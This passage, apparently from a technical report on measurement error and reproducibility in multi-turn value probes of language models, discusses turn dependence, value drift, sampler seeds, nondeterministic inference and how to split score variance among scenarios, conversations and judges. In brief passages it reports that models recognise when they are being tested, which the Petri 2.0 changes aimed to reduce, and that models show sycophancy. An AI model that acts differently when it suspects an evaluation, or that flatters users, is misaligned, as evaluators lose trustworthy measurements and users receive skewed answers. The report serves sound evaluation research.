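The first bracket is the variance for n independent turns, and the second is the factor by which dependence increases it. With λ = 0.57 and 20 turns, the factor is about 3.34. The conversation therefore contains as much information about the average rate as 20 / 3.34 ≈ 6 independent turns. The same calculation for other results of Simhi and colleagues gives:

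| Behaviour and dataset | λ | Effective turns out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, similar questions (SORRY-Bench) | 0.57 | 6 |
| Sycophancy, similar questions (user unsure of a correct answer) | 0.33 | 10 |
| Hallucination, similar questions (TriviaQA) | 0.12 | 16 |
| Refusal, shuffled questions (SORRY-Bench) | 0.09 | 17 |

The turns of a value probe all concern one scenario, so they are more like the similar questions than the shuffled ones. But λ for universalism would have to be estimated from conversations about universalism.

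Ignoring the dependence between replies makes the standard error too small. A hundred such refusal conversations contain 2,000 replies. If the refusal rate is 77%, treating the replies as independent gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, while the correct figure under this model is 1.7.

Even six may be too many. Simhi and colleagues found that turns two and three steps back had a small influence of their own, which the simple chain leaves out. The formula also assumes that every conversation tends towards the same long-run rate. If an early reply can lead the target to defend the temps, or to ignore them, for the rest of the conversation, then adding turns will measure that conversation more precisely but won't help much in predicting the next one.

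The safest solution is to treat the conversation as the unit of analysis. If a judge scores every turn, the researcher first averages the scores within each conversation and then calculates the standard error from the spread of those averages. This works for any pattern of dependence within a conversation and needs no estimate of λ. The 2,000 replies become 100 observations. Petri and Bloom already have the judge score whole transcripts, so their users only have to avoid counting turns as extra data. (Repeated conversations from one scenario are also related to each other, and need a further correction.)

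### Drift that levels off

In several experiments, the target changes more slowly as the conversation goes on, or stops changing. If each turn kept pushing it further in the same direction, the result of a probe would depend heavily on where the conversation stopped.

Two of these experiments mostly concern tasks. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions, then repeated a prompt such as "Are you sure?" for nine more turns. A two-state chain, in which each answer is either right or wrong, fitted the measured accuracy fairly well and usually predicted that accuracy would settle below its starting level. For Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematics questions, it predicted a fall from 41.4% to 25.8%. But the lowest accuracy measured in the ten turns was 36.4%, so the 25.8% is an extrapolation.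 Repeating the question without the challenge changed accuracy by less than 3 points, which suggests that pressure from the user caused most of the decline.

He and colleagues saw similar trends with opinion questions from international surveys, which are closer to values. Those questions have no right answer, so the researchers counted the model's first answer as correct. The score therefore started at 100% and could only go down.

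Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had models rewrite a passage over eight turns under strict style rules while the user kept asking for something more casual. They measured how far each model's word probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1. The difference fluctuated around a steady level, and reminders of the original goal usually lowered it. It also tended to fall after it had been high, which the researchers interpret as a force that pulls the model back.

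That interpretation goes further than the data, which support a stable level over eight turns but don't show that anything restores it. If the values varied at random around a fixed average, a high one would still usually be followed by a lower one, and regressing the change on the current value would give a slope of −1. The slope for Llama 3.1 70B was −1.05.

### Drift in values and opinions

Experiments on values and opinions have had more mixed results, partly because they measure different things. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on moral dilemmas and safety questions, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and asked again. GPT-5's stated position changed in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 24.9%. Random variation between repeated answers probably explains little of this, because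 only 1.7% of GPT-5's positions on political questions changed when it researched a political topic on the web instead of debating.

The researchers also varied conversation length from two to ten rounds, with one model trying to persuade the other. Stated positions moved early and then stabilised, while the actions the models chose kept changing. Five-turn and ten-turn probes of the same model might therefore yield the same stated beliefs but different actions.

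Values assigned by an instruction can fade during a conversation. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a prompt at the first turn told models to favour or reject a particular value, and the models then answered 100 questionnaire items in a single conversation. Across 50 repetitions per condition, their answers gradually became more neutral. By contrast, *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) found very little change in simulated societies where models played people with assigned values. By the stricter of two criteria, only 1.9% of GPT-4o's characters and 6.4% of those played by the small model Gemma 4 E4B changed position. The study compared each character's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two, so it would miss changes within a conversation and understate later ones.

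In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment most like a measurement of a model's values. One model played a user who adapted to the target's replies over ten turns, in ten scenarios that set universalism against power or self-direction against security. They scored the replies with a linear probe, a formula that estimates which values a text expresses from a model's internal activations, rather than with a judge. The probe's estimates correlated at about 0.65 with the value labels in annotated texts. Its input includes the conversation as well as the reply, so its score may partly reflect the user's words.

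The targets drifted even when neither side received any instruction. Between the first and last turns, Qwen3 14B moved 0.97 points towards universalism and away from power, where one point is a standard deviation of the formula's scores. Llama 3.1 8B moved 0.51 points in the same direction, and Llama 3.1 70B hardly moved. On the other pair of values, Qwen moved 0.87 points towards security, while both Llama models moved towards self-direction. Each figure averages only 25 conversations, five from each of five scenarios, so the smaller differences between models may be due to chance.

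Instructions to favour a value often lost their effect within these ten turns. When both the user and the target, Llama 3.1 8B, had instructions to favour power, the target still moved 1.15 points back towards universalism between the first and last turns. In many conversations where the two had opposite instructions, the instruction that matched the target's original preference prevailed. Liscio and colleagues recommend evaluating whole conversations, because an instruction that appears to work in the first reply can soon lose its effect.

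### Recurring end states and the choice of auditor

A conversation can change a lot and still end in a predictable place. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. Conversations between copies began close together and then separated into regions typical of each model. These regions are called attractors, after the states that a physical system keeps returning to. When Ko and Geiping repeated selected conversations with three random seeds, they ended in similar regions. The separation between models also appeared when neither side had a position to defend.

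The regions partly reflect style, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's habit of commenting on the conversation itself. The researchers also had each model fill in a short questionnaire about the topic after every turn, which measures opinions directly. Without assigned positions, the models settled at different levels of support for the statements under discussion and did not become steadily more extreme. On a scale from 1 to 5, Grok 4.1 remained relatively supportive and Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint.

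When two different models talked, they usually moved towards each other, but by different amounts. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67% of the way from its usual end point towards its partner's, while Claude Haiku moved 27%. Some models' opinions became more neutral, while Grok kept a strong position throughout. An auditor is also a conversation partner, so its style and opinions may affect where the target ends up, even if the auditor's instructions stay the same. If these results carry over to value probes, changing the auditor would alter the scores of a model like GPT-4.1 nano more than those of Claude Haiku.

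## What can be held fixed when a conversation is rerun

A researcher can rerun a probe with the same auditor, target, judge and scenario and still get a different conversation. Part of the difference comes from how computers run the models, and part from the auditor's freedom to write its own messages. Researchers can reduce both, though they do not always need an identical conversation.

### Two kinds of seed

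A seed instruction in Petri, or a seed configuration in Bloom, specifies what to test, while a sampler seed initializes the random number generator used to choose tokens. Reusing the same seed instruction or configuration does not fix the sampler seed.

Suppose, after the words "This rota is", the target gives "unfair" a probability of 0.6 and "uneven" 0.4. The sampler, the part of the software that picks each token, draws a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses "unfair" if the number is below 0.6.

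Before the draw, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "unfair" rises from 0.6 to 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.69. At a temperature of 0, the sampler always picks "unfair". A related setting, top-p, excludes unlikely tokens. In an example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 leaves only the first two.

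A computer's random numbers come from a fixed calculation, so the same sampler seed produces the same numbers in the same order. If the model's probabilities are also the same, the text will be identical, even at a high temperature.

### Why identical requests can give different text

The probabilities usually differ very slightly from one request to the next. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

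Even with random sampling turned off, the same prompt can give different results. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that the main cause is variation in batch size, rather than the common explanation that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on how many requests there are. An identical batch would give identical results, but users can't control how busy the server is.

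The company asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3 235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The 1,000 responses included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company replaced the routines that do the arithmetic with versions that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

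Changing the type or number of graphics processors can also change the order in which numbers are added, so a fixed batch size does not guarantee the same order when a second lab uses different machines.

### Deterministic modes and commercial services

Researchers who run open-weight models themselves can do so with SGLang or vLLM, two widely used inference engines that now have a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of 50 trials each, in which SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs and its deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode also works above temperature 0, because users can set a sampler seed for each request. It slowed SGLang by 34% on average, compared with a 62% slowdown in Thinking Machines Lab's demonstration.

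The equivalent mode in vLLM is still in beta. Its developers have verified it on models such as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS 120B (vLLM, *Batch Invariance*). Results repeat only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM (vLLM, *Reproducibility*).

Commercial services let users hold less fixed. OpenAI has deprecated its seed setting and never guaranteed identical output, according to its *Create chat completion* page. OpenAI's replies can include a system fingerprint, a code that changes when OpenAI changes the configuration behind the model. A user in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, found no seed setting in the newer interface that OpenAI recommends. Google Cloud accepts a seed but promises only a "best effort" to repeat the response.

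Some newer models can't be run at temperature 0. The latest Gemini models ignore the temperature setting, according to Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. Claude Fable 5 requires the temperature to be 1 or left unset, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page.

A provider can also change a model without renaming it. OpenAI lists a dated version of GPT-5.5 but only undated names for its GPT-6 models, so a GPT-6 name doesn't show whether the model has changed. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* announced that text from three existing models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, carries a watermark. Text watermarks usually work by slightly changing which tokens the sampler picks. If this one does, conversations from October and November were sampled slightly differently under the same model name.

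Providers eventually retire the models they host. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. After that date, nobody will be able to use OpenAI's API to repeat the debates in which Geng and colleagues saw GPT-5 change its stated positions.

### How one token separates two runs

Suppose a lab reruns the warehouse conversation with all the sampler seeds unchanged, but the server is busier than before.

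1. At one point in the target's first reply, the random number is 0.6000 in both runs. In the first run, "unfair" has a probability of 0.6001, so the sampler picks it. In the second, a rounding difference has lowered the probability to 0.5999, and the sampler picks "uneven".
2. The target continues from the word it has just written. In the first run it recommends sharing the night shifts. In the second it remarks that an uneven rota may be what the manager wants.
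3. The auditor argues with the first reply and thanks the target for the second. It draws the same random numbers in both runs but applies them to different probabilities, so the shared seed no longer keeps the runs together.
4. The two transcripts move further apart, and the judge gives them a 5 and a 3.

A long conversation has many points where a rerun can diverge from the original. If each message had a 95% chance of matching the original, given that everything before it matched, a conversation of 30 messages would match completely only 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21% of the time. Microsoft similarly warns users of its OpenAI service that allowing longer responses generally makes them less repeatable, even with a seed.

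### One sampler seed is one draw

Even perfect control of the sampler doesn't make a score more precise. In an invented example, a researcher runs the warehouse scenario ten times on a deterministic engine with the sampler seed set to 1, and the score is 5 every time. The standard deviation is zero because each run repeats the same conversation, so the ten runs count as only one observation.

Another researcher uses seeds 1 to 10 and gets the scores 5, 3, 6, 5, 4, 7, 5, 2, 6 and 5. The mean is 4.8 and the standard deviation is about 1.5, so the standard error for this scenario is 1.5 / √10 ≈ 0.47. The spread in scores shows how much the score depends on chance. The researcher chose the seeds in advance and recorded them, so a second lab with the same set-up can still reproduce each conversation.

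Repeated requests to a commercial model at its default temperature are independent draws, so researchers without a seed setting can't replay a conversation exactly but can still estimate variance. Giving two different targets the same seed doesn't help, because they assign different probabilities to the next word and the same random numbers soon produce unrelated conversations.

### The same text, scores or conclusion

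A researcher who calls a result reproducible may mean that a second lab would get the same text, the same distribution of scores or the same conclusion, and each of these needs different controls.

The lab has to run all three models itself in a deterministic mode, with the original hardware, software versions and sampler seeds, to get the same text. An exact rerun is useful for finding faults, for example checking that a code change didn't affect the results. For most other purposes a saved transcript is enough, because anyone can read it or have another judge score it. An exact rerun would also repeat any mistake in the original study, such as a badly worded rubric.

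To get the same distribution of scores, the second lab needs the same model versions, settings and scenarios (or scenarios from the same source), but not the same sampler seeds. The two labs' averages will still differ a little by chance. If each lab runs 100 conversations, with the same scatter as in the earlier power example, a gap of half a point would not be unusual. With ten conversations each, even a gap of 1.5 points could arise from identical procedures, so a replication that small would rarely contradict the original.

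A conclusion such as "one model protects absent people more than another" can hold even when the scores change. Anthropic had tested four Claude models for a bias towards options linked to themselves, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased. Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison with Bloom, using three sets of 50 conversations per model, and got the same ranking but different scores. The replication wasn't fully independent, because they gave Bloom example transcripts modelled on the original test.

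A stricter check would change the auditor, the judge and the model that writes the scenarios. If the ranking reversed with a new auditor, the original conclusion would apply only to conversations with the old auditor.

### Four ways to limit variation

Short of reproducing the whole text, researchers can fix some parts of a conversation and leave others free.

| Control | What stays the same | What still varies |
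|---|---|---|
| Bloom seed configuration | Behaviour description, examples, models and settings | Scenarios and all messages |
| Fixed scenarios | The situation and the simulated user | All messages |
| Scripted user messages | Everything the user writes | The target's replies |
| Shared opening | All messages up to a chosen turn | All messages after it |

Running Bloom twice from one configuration can produce new scenarios as well as new conversations. The two sets of scenarios are comparable because they share a configuration, but only if the same model writes both. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write political prompts, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more prompts with a Democratic slant than any other model.

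Saving and reusing the scenarios removes this variation and puts every target in the same situations. More detailed scenarios hold more of the conversation fixed. Petri's auditor fills in whatever the seed instruction leaves out, so two targets tested with the same instruction can still meet quite different users.

Scripted messages remove the auditor's influence. In single-turn tests, Bloom can send every target exactly the same text. Over several turns, a script written for one target's replies may not fit another's. Suppose the second message in the warehouse script is "The permanent staff have children, so let's use your first version." This makes sense if the target offered two versions of the rota. Another target might have sent only one, or asked how many nights the temps already work. The manager would then appear to have misread the reply or ignored the question, and the score would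 partly reflect how the target deals with a confused user.

A scripted user message that doesn't fit the model's reply can also reveal the test to the model. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) lists implausible user behaviour among the signs by which a model can recognize a test. A script taken from conversations with one of the models under comparison will fit that model best, and its poorer fit with the others could be mistaken for a difference in values. Vaguer messages, such as "I'd rather keep it as I asked", fit more replies but put less pressure on the target.

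A researcher can hold the opening fixed by saving a conversation at, say, the fourth turn and letting the auditor and target continue it several times independently. The variation in the continuations' scores shows how much of the outcome is still undecided at that point. Suppose that fresh conversations from one scenario have a score variance of 2.25, while continuations of the same opening have a variance of 0.81, averaged over several openings. The other 1.44, or 64% of the total, comes from differences between the openings. The researcher needs several openings because one unusual early reply would affect every continuation of that opening.

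Some providers make saved conversations harder to reuse. Claude Fable 5.2 reasons before it replies, and developers send this reasoning back in blocks with the next request. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, if somebody edits an earlier message and then sends back reasoning that followed it, the request fails by default. The blocks also work only in the account that produced them, or one linked to it. If a second lab replays the opening from its own unlinked account, the request succeeds but the service drops the blocks, so the target continues from the same visible messages without its earlier reasoning. This could change what it does next.

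### How Petri's updates affect comparisons

A score also depends on the version of the tool. For Petri's second version, released in January 2026, Anthropic rewrote many of the pilot's 111 seed instructions and added 70 new ones. It also added a realism classifier, a model that checks the auditor's messages and requests a rewrite if they seem implausible.

These changes were meant to stop targets from recognizing the test, and they partly worked. Among Claude models, the rate at which targets showed that awareness fell by a median of 22% with the rewritten instructions, 37% with the classifier and 47% with both. But several targets also took less initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that this was likely because opportunities to act now came later and among more mundane material, so some targets missed them. Someone comparing scores from the two versions could have mistaken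 the effect of the changed test for a model becoming more cautious.

Adding scenarios also changes an average directly. Suppose a target shows some behaviour in 22 of the original 111 scenarios, or 20%, and in none of the 70 new ones. Its rate falls to 22 in 181, or 12%, although its behaviour has not changed. Anthropic advises reading the scores mainly as comparisons between models, because their absolute level depends on how many of the scenarios could bring out the behaviour.

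The third version lets users adjust the auditor and the target separately. An add-on called Dish, described by Anthropic, can test the target with its real system message and the software that normally surrounds it. The results published with the second version used a realism filter and a 0–1 scoring scale. The current defaults in Meridian Labs' manual leave the filter off, and the scale is now 1–10.

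Reinstalling the second version might not be enough to repeat its published audits. Those audits used GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as auditors, and Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement from its API on 30 November 2026.

A researcher who has to update mid-project can run one unchanged target on both versions and measure how much the results shift. Other targets may shift by a different amount, since the realism changes affected recent Claude models more than most. Rerunning every target in the comparison on one version is safer, if they are all still available.

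### What a replicable report must record

Some of this information is impossible to recover later, so researchers need to save it during the run:

- the exact name and version of the target, the auditor, the judge and any model that wrote scenarios, with the provider, the dates of the runs and any system fingerprints
- each model's temperature, top-p, reasoning effort and output limit, and its sampler seeds, or a note that the service didn't accept them
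- for models run locally, the inference engine and its version, the type and number of processors, the numerical precision, and whether the deterministic mode was on
- the version of Petri, Bloom or other software, and every option, including defaults such as the turn limit, rollback, prefilled replies and the realism filter
- the full seed instructions or seed configuration, the scenarios generated from them, and any scripts or shared openings
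- the judge's instructions and rubric, the scale, the threshold for an elicitation rate, and the number of times the judge scored each transcript
- the number of scenarios, the number of conversations per scenario, and the rule for ending a conversation
- any failed, refused, repeated or excluded conversations, and any replies that came from a substitute model after a refusal
- every complete transcript, including branches abandoned through rollback, with its separate scores and the judge's explanations

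## Dividing a score's variance among scenarios, conversations and judges

A low score in an interactive probe can come from a hard scenario, a conversation that happened to go badly, or a strict judge. A researcher who knows how much each contributes can collect data that reduces the largest source of error. For example, if the main problem is that one strict judge scored every conversation, adding more conversations won't help.

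*CyclicJudge*, which takes the average score from a whole panel of judges as the quantity to estimate, splits each score into five parts:

score = mean + scenario effect + conversation effect + judge offset + residual

Suppose a target's mean score for universalism is 6. The warehouse scenario lowers this target's scores by 1.5 on average. In one run the target happens to object firmly, which adds 1. The judge is stricter than the panel, which subtracts 0.5. These parts add up to 5, so if the judge gives a 6, the residual is +1. The residual covers everything else, including chance in the judge's answer and any tendency of this judge to score this scenario unusually high or low.

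A study with n scenarios, m conversations per scenario and K judges who each score every conversation has n × m × K scores. Their average contains n scenario effects, n × m conversation effects and n × m × K residuals, and averaging independent quantities divides their variance by their number. The same K judges score everything, however, so the average contains only K judge offsets, no matter how many transcripts there are. The variance of the average is therefore

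Var = (scenario variance) / n + (conversation variance) / (n × m) + (residual variance) / (n × m × K) + (judge variance) / K × (P − K) / (P − 1),

where P is the number of judges on the panel. The last factor corrects for drawing judges from a small panel without repeats. It is 1 for a single judge and 0 when the whole panel takes part, because *CyclicJudge* defines the offsets so that they add up to zero. Any bias that all the judges share stays in the mean, where this method can't detect it.

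| Extra data | Scenario term | Conversation term | Residual term | Judge term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More scenarios | shrinks | shrinks | shrinks | unchanged |
| More conversations per scenario | unchanged | shrinks | shrinks | unchanged |
| More judges | unchanged | unchanged | shrinks | shrinks |

### Estimating the components from repeated runs

To separate all four components, a researcher needs at least two conversations per scenario and at least two judges for every transcript. Here is an invented data set with three scenarios:

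| Conversation | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, first run | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Warehouse, second run | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Landlord, first run | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Landlord, second run | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| School trip, first run | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| School trip, second run | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The calculation in *CyclicJudge* starts with the residual and works upwards:

1. Residual variance: Judge 1 is 1 point above the overall average and Judge 2 is 1 point below. Subtract the conversation's average and the judge's offset from each score. For the first score, this leaves 7 − 5 − 1 = 1. The squares of all twelve remainders add up to 8, and dividing by (6 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 5 gives 1.6.
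2. Conversation variance: The two averages within each scenario differ by 2 points, which is a variance of 2. Residual noise accounts for 1.6 / 2 = 0.8 of this, since each average combines two judges. The other 1.2 is the conversation variance.
3. Scenario variance: The scenario averages are 4, 6 and 8, with a variance of 4. Differences between runs account for 2 / 2 = 1 of this, which leaves 3.
4. Judge variance: The average squared offset is 1. Noise in the offsets themselves accounts for about 0.13, which leaves 0.87.

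These subtractions sometimes give a negative number, which researchers by convention replace with zero. (Three scenarios are also far too few for a real estimate.)

With a panel of two judges, the variance of the overall average is 3/3 + 1.2/6 + 1.6/12 ≈ 1.33, for a standard error of 1.15. Dividing the variance of the three scenario averages by three gives the same 1.33. When every scenario has the same number of runs and judges, a researcher who only needs a standard error can therefore average all the scores within each scenario and use the spread of those averages. Treating the twelve scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.70, which is much too small.

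The separate components help predict how another design would perform. With 50 scenarios, one conversation each and one of the two judges, the variance would be (3 + 1.2 + 1.6) / 50 + 0.87 ≈ 0.98, and the judge would account for 88% of it. Adding the second judge would cut the standard error from 0.99 to 0.32.

### Components in MT-Bench and MindEval

*CyclicJudge* estimates the variance components for two existing tests, neither of which measures values. MT-Bench consists of 80 general questions, each with a follow-up. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), which is closer to an interactive probe, has one model play a therapy patient from a detailed profile while the target plays the clinician. *CyclicJudge* uses a version with 50 patients and ten-turn sessions.

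Five models served as both targets and judges: Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each target went through MT-Bench ten times and MindEval five times, and all five judges scored everything, which gave 4,000 and 1,250 scores per target. The variances were:

| Component | Qwen | Llama | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench: scenarios | 1.530 | 0.882 | 0.634 | 0.408 | 0.393 |
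| MT-Bench: conversations | 0.266 | 0.238 | 0.076 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MT-Bench: judges | 0.947 | 0.503 | 0.339 | 0.435 | 0.427 |
| MT-Bench: residual | 1.486 | 1.130 | 0.564 | 0.661 | 0.830 |
| MindEval: scenarios | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| MindEval: conversations | 0.100 | 0.019 | 0.047 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| MindEval: judges | 0.523 | 0.280 | 0.132 | 0.150 | 0.155 |
| MindEval: residual | 0.159 | 0.069 | 0.207 | 0.103 | 0.061 |

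In a study with one conversation per scenario and one judge, the choice of judge accounts for more than 94% of the variance of the average score, based on the first three MT-Bench components and the residual. This is because the formula divides every term except the judge variance by 80.

Conversation variances on MindEval and MT-Bench can't be compared directly, because the two tests use different scales. *CyclicJudge* concludes from the lower variances on MindEval that randomness averages out over a long session. If this held in general, long probes would need fewer repeats. However, MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10, while *CyclicJudge* gives the MindEval scale as 1 to 5. Stretching a range of 4 points to 9 multiplies every variance by (9/4)² ≈ 5.1. Pombal and colleagues describe the MindEval scale as 1 to 6, which would make the factor (9/5)² ≈ 3.2.

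| Conversation variance | Qwen | Llama | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.266 | 0.238 | 0.076 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MindEval, if the scale is 1–5 | 0.506 | 0.096 | 0.238 | 0.081 | 0.010 |
| MindEval, if the scale is 1–6 | 0.324 | 0.062 | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.006 |

With either factor, conversation variance is higher on MindEval than on MT-Bench for four of the five models, though for Claude it is negligible on both tests. MindEval's variance is higher even though its score averages five criteria, which should make it steadier. Path dependence could explain the result. In addition, MindEval's patient is simulated by a model whose messages vary from run to run, which adds a source of variation that MT-Bench lacks.

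The comparison doesn't prove that long conversations are noisier, because the tests also differ in subject and scoring. A proper test would run the same scenarios at two lengths and compare the spread between repeated runs. Pombal and colleagues ran the same scenarios at 20 and 40 messages but compared average performance, which was lower in the longer sessions.

The scenario variances remain much lower on MindEval after rescaling. *CyclicJudge* attributes this to every session testing the same skills with a different patient. A value probe that tests universalism in fifty similar workplaces could show the same pattern.

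### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variance that lies between scenarios:

ICC = (scenario variance) / (scenario variance + conversation variance).

If the ICC is 1, all conversations from one scenario get the same score, so repeating them adds no information. If it is 0, two conversations from the same scenario are no more alike than two from different scenarios. The ICC is a ratio, so it doesn't depend on the scoring scale. In the table above, it ranges from 0.79 to 1 for MT-Bench, but only from 0.25 (Qwen) to 0.71 (Claude) for MindEval.

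Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, estimated the ICC from an unusually large number of repeats. They gave models questions from GAIA, which call for several steps of reasoning and tool use, and FRAMES, which require facts from several documents. In the main experiments, each model attempted every question 64 times, and a judge marked each answer right or wrong. On FRAMES, the ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight models. On GAIA it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77:

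| GAIA level | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 questions) | 22.7% | 0.56 | 62.3% | 0.77 |
| 2 (86 questions) | 23.2% | 0.66 | 54.2% | 0.75 |
| 3 (26 questions) | 6.6% | 0.30 | 44.2% | 0.63 |

With m repeats per scenario, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1) × ICC times what it would be if all the conversations were independent. GPT-4o on level 1 has 64 repeats per scenario and an ICC of 0.56, so the factor is 1 + 63 × 0.56 ≈ 36. Its 3,392 attempts therefore estimate the average about as precisely as 93 independent ones would.

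Mustahsan and colleagues leave this factor out of their simple formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p) / (T × n)), where p is accuracy, T is the number of trials and n is the number of questions. The formula treats 64 attempts at one question as attempts at 64 different questions. This contradicts their own variance decomposition, which divides the variance between questions by n alone. For GPT-4o on level 1, the simple formula gives a 95% interval of 1.4 percentage points either side of the average. The interval they print is 8.7 points either side, which matches the decomposition. Their published intervals are therefore sound, but anyone who copied the simple formula would get intervals about six times too narrow.

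Their method of estimating the ICC is also biased. They use the variance of the question averages without the subtraction in step 3 above, so they count chance differences between the averages as differences between questions. The error is largest when there are few trials. For GPT-4o on level 3, their estimate fell from 0.43 with two trials to 0.30 with 64. If the true value is about 0.30, omitting the subtraction would by itself raise a two-trial estimate to about 0.48, which is enough to explain the whole fall.

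Partly because of this fall, they recommend 8 to 16 trials per question for a stable ICC on structured tasks and at least 32 on complex reasoning. With the subtraction, even two trials per question would give a noisy estimate that is roughly right on average. Researchers who can't run 32 conversations per scenario can still estimate the ICC by running two or three in each of many scenarios.

A high ICC doesn't necessarily mean that a model behaves consistently. Mustahsan and colleagues take the rise in ICC on level 3 questions, from 0.30 for GPT-4o to 0.63 for GPT-5, as a sign that GPT-5 is more consistent. But their figures imply that the variance between attempts at the same question roughly doubled, from 0.04 to 0.09. GPT-4o had a low ICC because it failed nearly every level 3 question nearly every time, so its scores hardly differed between questions. Similarly, a target that reliably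 protected absent people in every scenario would have a low ICC, because its scores would differ little between scenarios.

### Conversations that vary more than scenarios

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) measured the variance components in spoken conversations. It tests voice agents that handle calls about flights, staff matters and IT problems. A simulated caller has a goal, a personality and a decision tree that specifies how to respond to the agent's offers. For the variance analysis, each of four systems went through 213 scenarios five times. Where a metric needed a judge, the same judge scored every conversation three times.

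The researchers fitted a separate model for each system and metric. Shares of the total variance for four of the nine metrics, as ranges across the four systems, were:

| Metric | Scenarios | Conversations | Judge reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 33–47% | 53–67% | no judge |
| Keeping to policies and facts | 21–42% | 40–65% | 14–21% |
| Moving the conversation forward | 4–21% | 54–59% | 23–37% |
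| Being concise | 8–26% | 42–57% | 30–38% |

Repeated conversations accounted for more of the variance than scenarios did, for every system and metric but one. The exception was GPT-Realtime-1.5's score for keeping to policies and facts, where scenarios accounted for 41.9% of the variance and conversations for 40.4%. Of the nine metrics, this is probably the closest to measuring a value, because it covers whether the agent follows its rules and represents them honestly.

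The type of score partly explains the pattern. Task completion is either 0 or 1, and an agent that succeeds half the time in a given scenario has the largest possible variance between runs. An elicitation rate has the same property because each conversation either reaches the threshold or doesn't. A 1-to-10 score from the same transcripts could have a higher ICC.

Bogavelli and colleagues attribute the variation between conversations to the agents' randomness. They had regenerated any conversation in which the simulated caller departed from its instructions, which was 12% of the total in a check on four systems. But a simulated caller that follows its instructions can still word things differently each time, so some of the variation may come from the caller, just as it may come from the auditor in a value probe.

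The systems also differed in which scenarios were hard for them. This interaction between system and scenario accounted for 4% to 18% of the variance in scores, so a scenario effect estimated for one system can't be assumed to apply to another.

Conversation variance was larger than scenario variance in EVA-Bench and for four of the five targets in MindEval. Scenario variance was larger on MT-Bench and most of GAIA and FRAMES. A value probe with similar scenarios and a live auditor is more like EVA-Bench and MindEval than the others, so a planner without pilot data should probably expect an ICC below 0.5.

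### Rerunning a judge and replacing it

Some studies find that judges add almost no noise, whereas *CyclicJudge* finds that they dominate it. These findings differ mostly because the researchers repeated different things. When the same judge scores a transcript again, only the random variation in its answer changes, and that variation is part of the residual. When a different judge scores it, the offset changes too.

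In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 120 expert questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Three judges voted on whether each response contained particular claims, 5,414 in all. The researchers collected three sets of responses from each chatbot and had the judges score each set three times. When the judges rescored the same responses, a chatbot's result had a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.18 percentage points. With new responses, the standard deviation was 0.25 to 0.45 points, so the researchers recommend spending money on new responses rather than on rerunning judges.

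The three judges, however, accepted very different shares of the claims: 41.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 53.6% for GPT-5.4 and 63.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Replacing the strictest judge with the most lenient would have changed the pass rate by about 22 points, more than a hundred times the rerun noise. Rerun noise was small partly because of the majority vote and the averaging over thousands of claims. It would be larger with fifty transcripts and one judge.

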